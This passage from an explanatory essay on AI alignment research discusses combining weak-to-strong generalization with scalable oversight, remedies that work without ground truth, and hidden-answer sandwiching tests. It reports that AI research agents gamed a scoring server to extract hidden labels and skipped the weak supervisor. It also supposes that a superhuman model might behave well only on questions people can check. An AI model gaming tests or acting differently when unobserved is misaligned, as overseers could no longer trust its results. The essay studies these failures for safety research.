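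Jan Leike, who worked on the study by Burns and colleagues, favours combining the two approaches. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike (2023) suggests having people judge cases with AI help, then training a strong model to extend those judgments to new cases. Developers could also train a model with one approach and check it with the other. Leike dislikes relying on generalization alone for tasks nobody can check, calling it a "leap of faith". A superhuman model would probably recognize such tasks, so it would be most likely to turn against people during them.

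Leike also roughly estimates how far a combination might reach. The target is a model trained with up to 10,000 times as much computing power as a human-level one, or four factors of ten. Simple weak-to-strong training might cover one factor. The fact that judging work is easier than doing it might cover one or two more, leaving one or two for assisted oversight. Leike says these are guesses, but they show why someone might expect neither approach to be enough alone.

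Combining the two approaches is safer only if they fail on different cases. If developers filter the assisted judgments by confidence before training the student, the cases where assistance didn't help will drop out again, and the student's performance on them will depend entirely on generalization.

### Which remedies still work without ground truth?

Developers can still apply many of the remedies for missing hard cases when nobody knows the right answers, but they can no longer choose good settings or find out whether the remedies worked.

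| Remedy | Possible on cases nobody can check? | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas and softer weights | Yes | How many of the added labels are wrong |
| Confident cases that resemble hard ones | Yes | Whether the student applies the pattern to hard cases |
| Trusted labels | Only if the answer becomes known later | Nothing, for the cases that get them |
| The student's own answers | Yes, with a classifier trained on easier cases | Whether the classifier works on harder ones |
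| Intermediate models | Yes | How many errors each step adds |
| Debate or critique | Yes, if the judge can check the claims | How often the judge is persuaded wrongly |

Some evidence that a student model has learned the right thing doesn't require ground truth. Burns and colleagues suggest that such a student should disagree with the supervisor where the supervisor is wrong, need little change to its existing knowledge, and give consistent answers. Leike proposes checking consistency in many ways, such as rephrasing a question or comparing a model's answer to a whole task with its answers to the parts. Each new check makes it harder for a model's false answers to stay consistent.

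Checking a model's answers for consistency can reveal errors, but it can't prove that the answers are right. In the experiments with majority votes, models often became more consistent by settling on a wrong answer.

The AI agents in the study by Wen and colleagues also developed alternatives to a strict filter. One method trains first on the half of the examples on which the supervisor is most confident, then on all the examples with smaller updates. It recovered 68% of the performance gap on chat preferences. Another method keeps only half of the examples, but favours those with moderately high confidence over those with the highest, and also uses other signals from the student to select them. It recovered 75%, compared with 23% for the best method that the human researchers tuned.

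These methods train without ground-truth labels, but the agents found them by submitting many attempts to a server that scored each one against the true answers. On a task with no known answers, nobody could have distinguished these methods from the ones that failed.

### Tests with hidden answers

The best available substitute is to use questions whose answers are known but hidden from the supervisor. In a *sandwiching* experiment, non-experts supervise a model on questions that experts in the field can answer, and the experts' answers stay hidden until the end. The LessWrong essay *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization* proposes comparing the two approaches in its title this way, with no other restrictions on the methods, when there is no reason to think the models are working against their evaluators.

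Researchers could test a filter by having non-experts label a set of questions, then training one student model on all the labels and another on only those left after the filter discards the doubtful questions. They could then use experts' answers to measure each student's accuracy on new questions of the kind the filter discards, which is unknown in real supervision.

Keeping the true labels hidden is difficult. Wen and colleagues removed all the labels from the agents' workspaces and scored their predictions on a separate server. Some agents still worked out true labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Others tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. On coding tasks, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, so they no longer needed the weak supervisor. Limiting submissions prevented such tricks only when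 the limit was as low as about ten. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

A final test on new tasks is therefore essential. The agents hadn't used mathematics or coding while developing their best method, which recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. Their second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made results worse in coding.

Anthropic's later report *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* calls it "enormously challenging" to measure whether alignment research has succeeded. In that project, Claude trained models to do better on public benchmarks for common failures. These benchmarks are useful, but they cover problems people already know how to recognize.

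Hidden-answer tests have a similar limit, because the gap between a novice and an expert may be much smaller than the gap between people and a superhuman model. Experts' answers may also be in the student's pretraining data, so new questions, or forecasts whose outcomes aren't known yet, would be better. If a model can detect which questions people can check, it could also behave well on those and differently on others.

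The number of questions also limits what a test can show. If a model makes no mistakes on 300 hidden-answer questions, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate on similar questions is below 1%. It could still make about 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions. This may be acceptable in a low-stakes setting, where retraining can correct the mistakes that people find. Showing with the same confidence that the model averages less than one mistake per 10,000 decisions would require it to answer about 30,000 questions without an error, and experts would have to know the answers to all of them.
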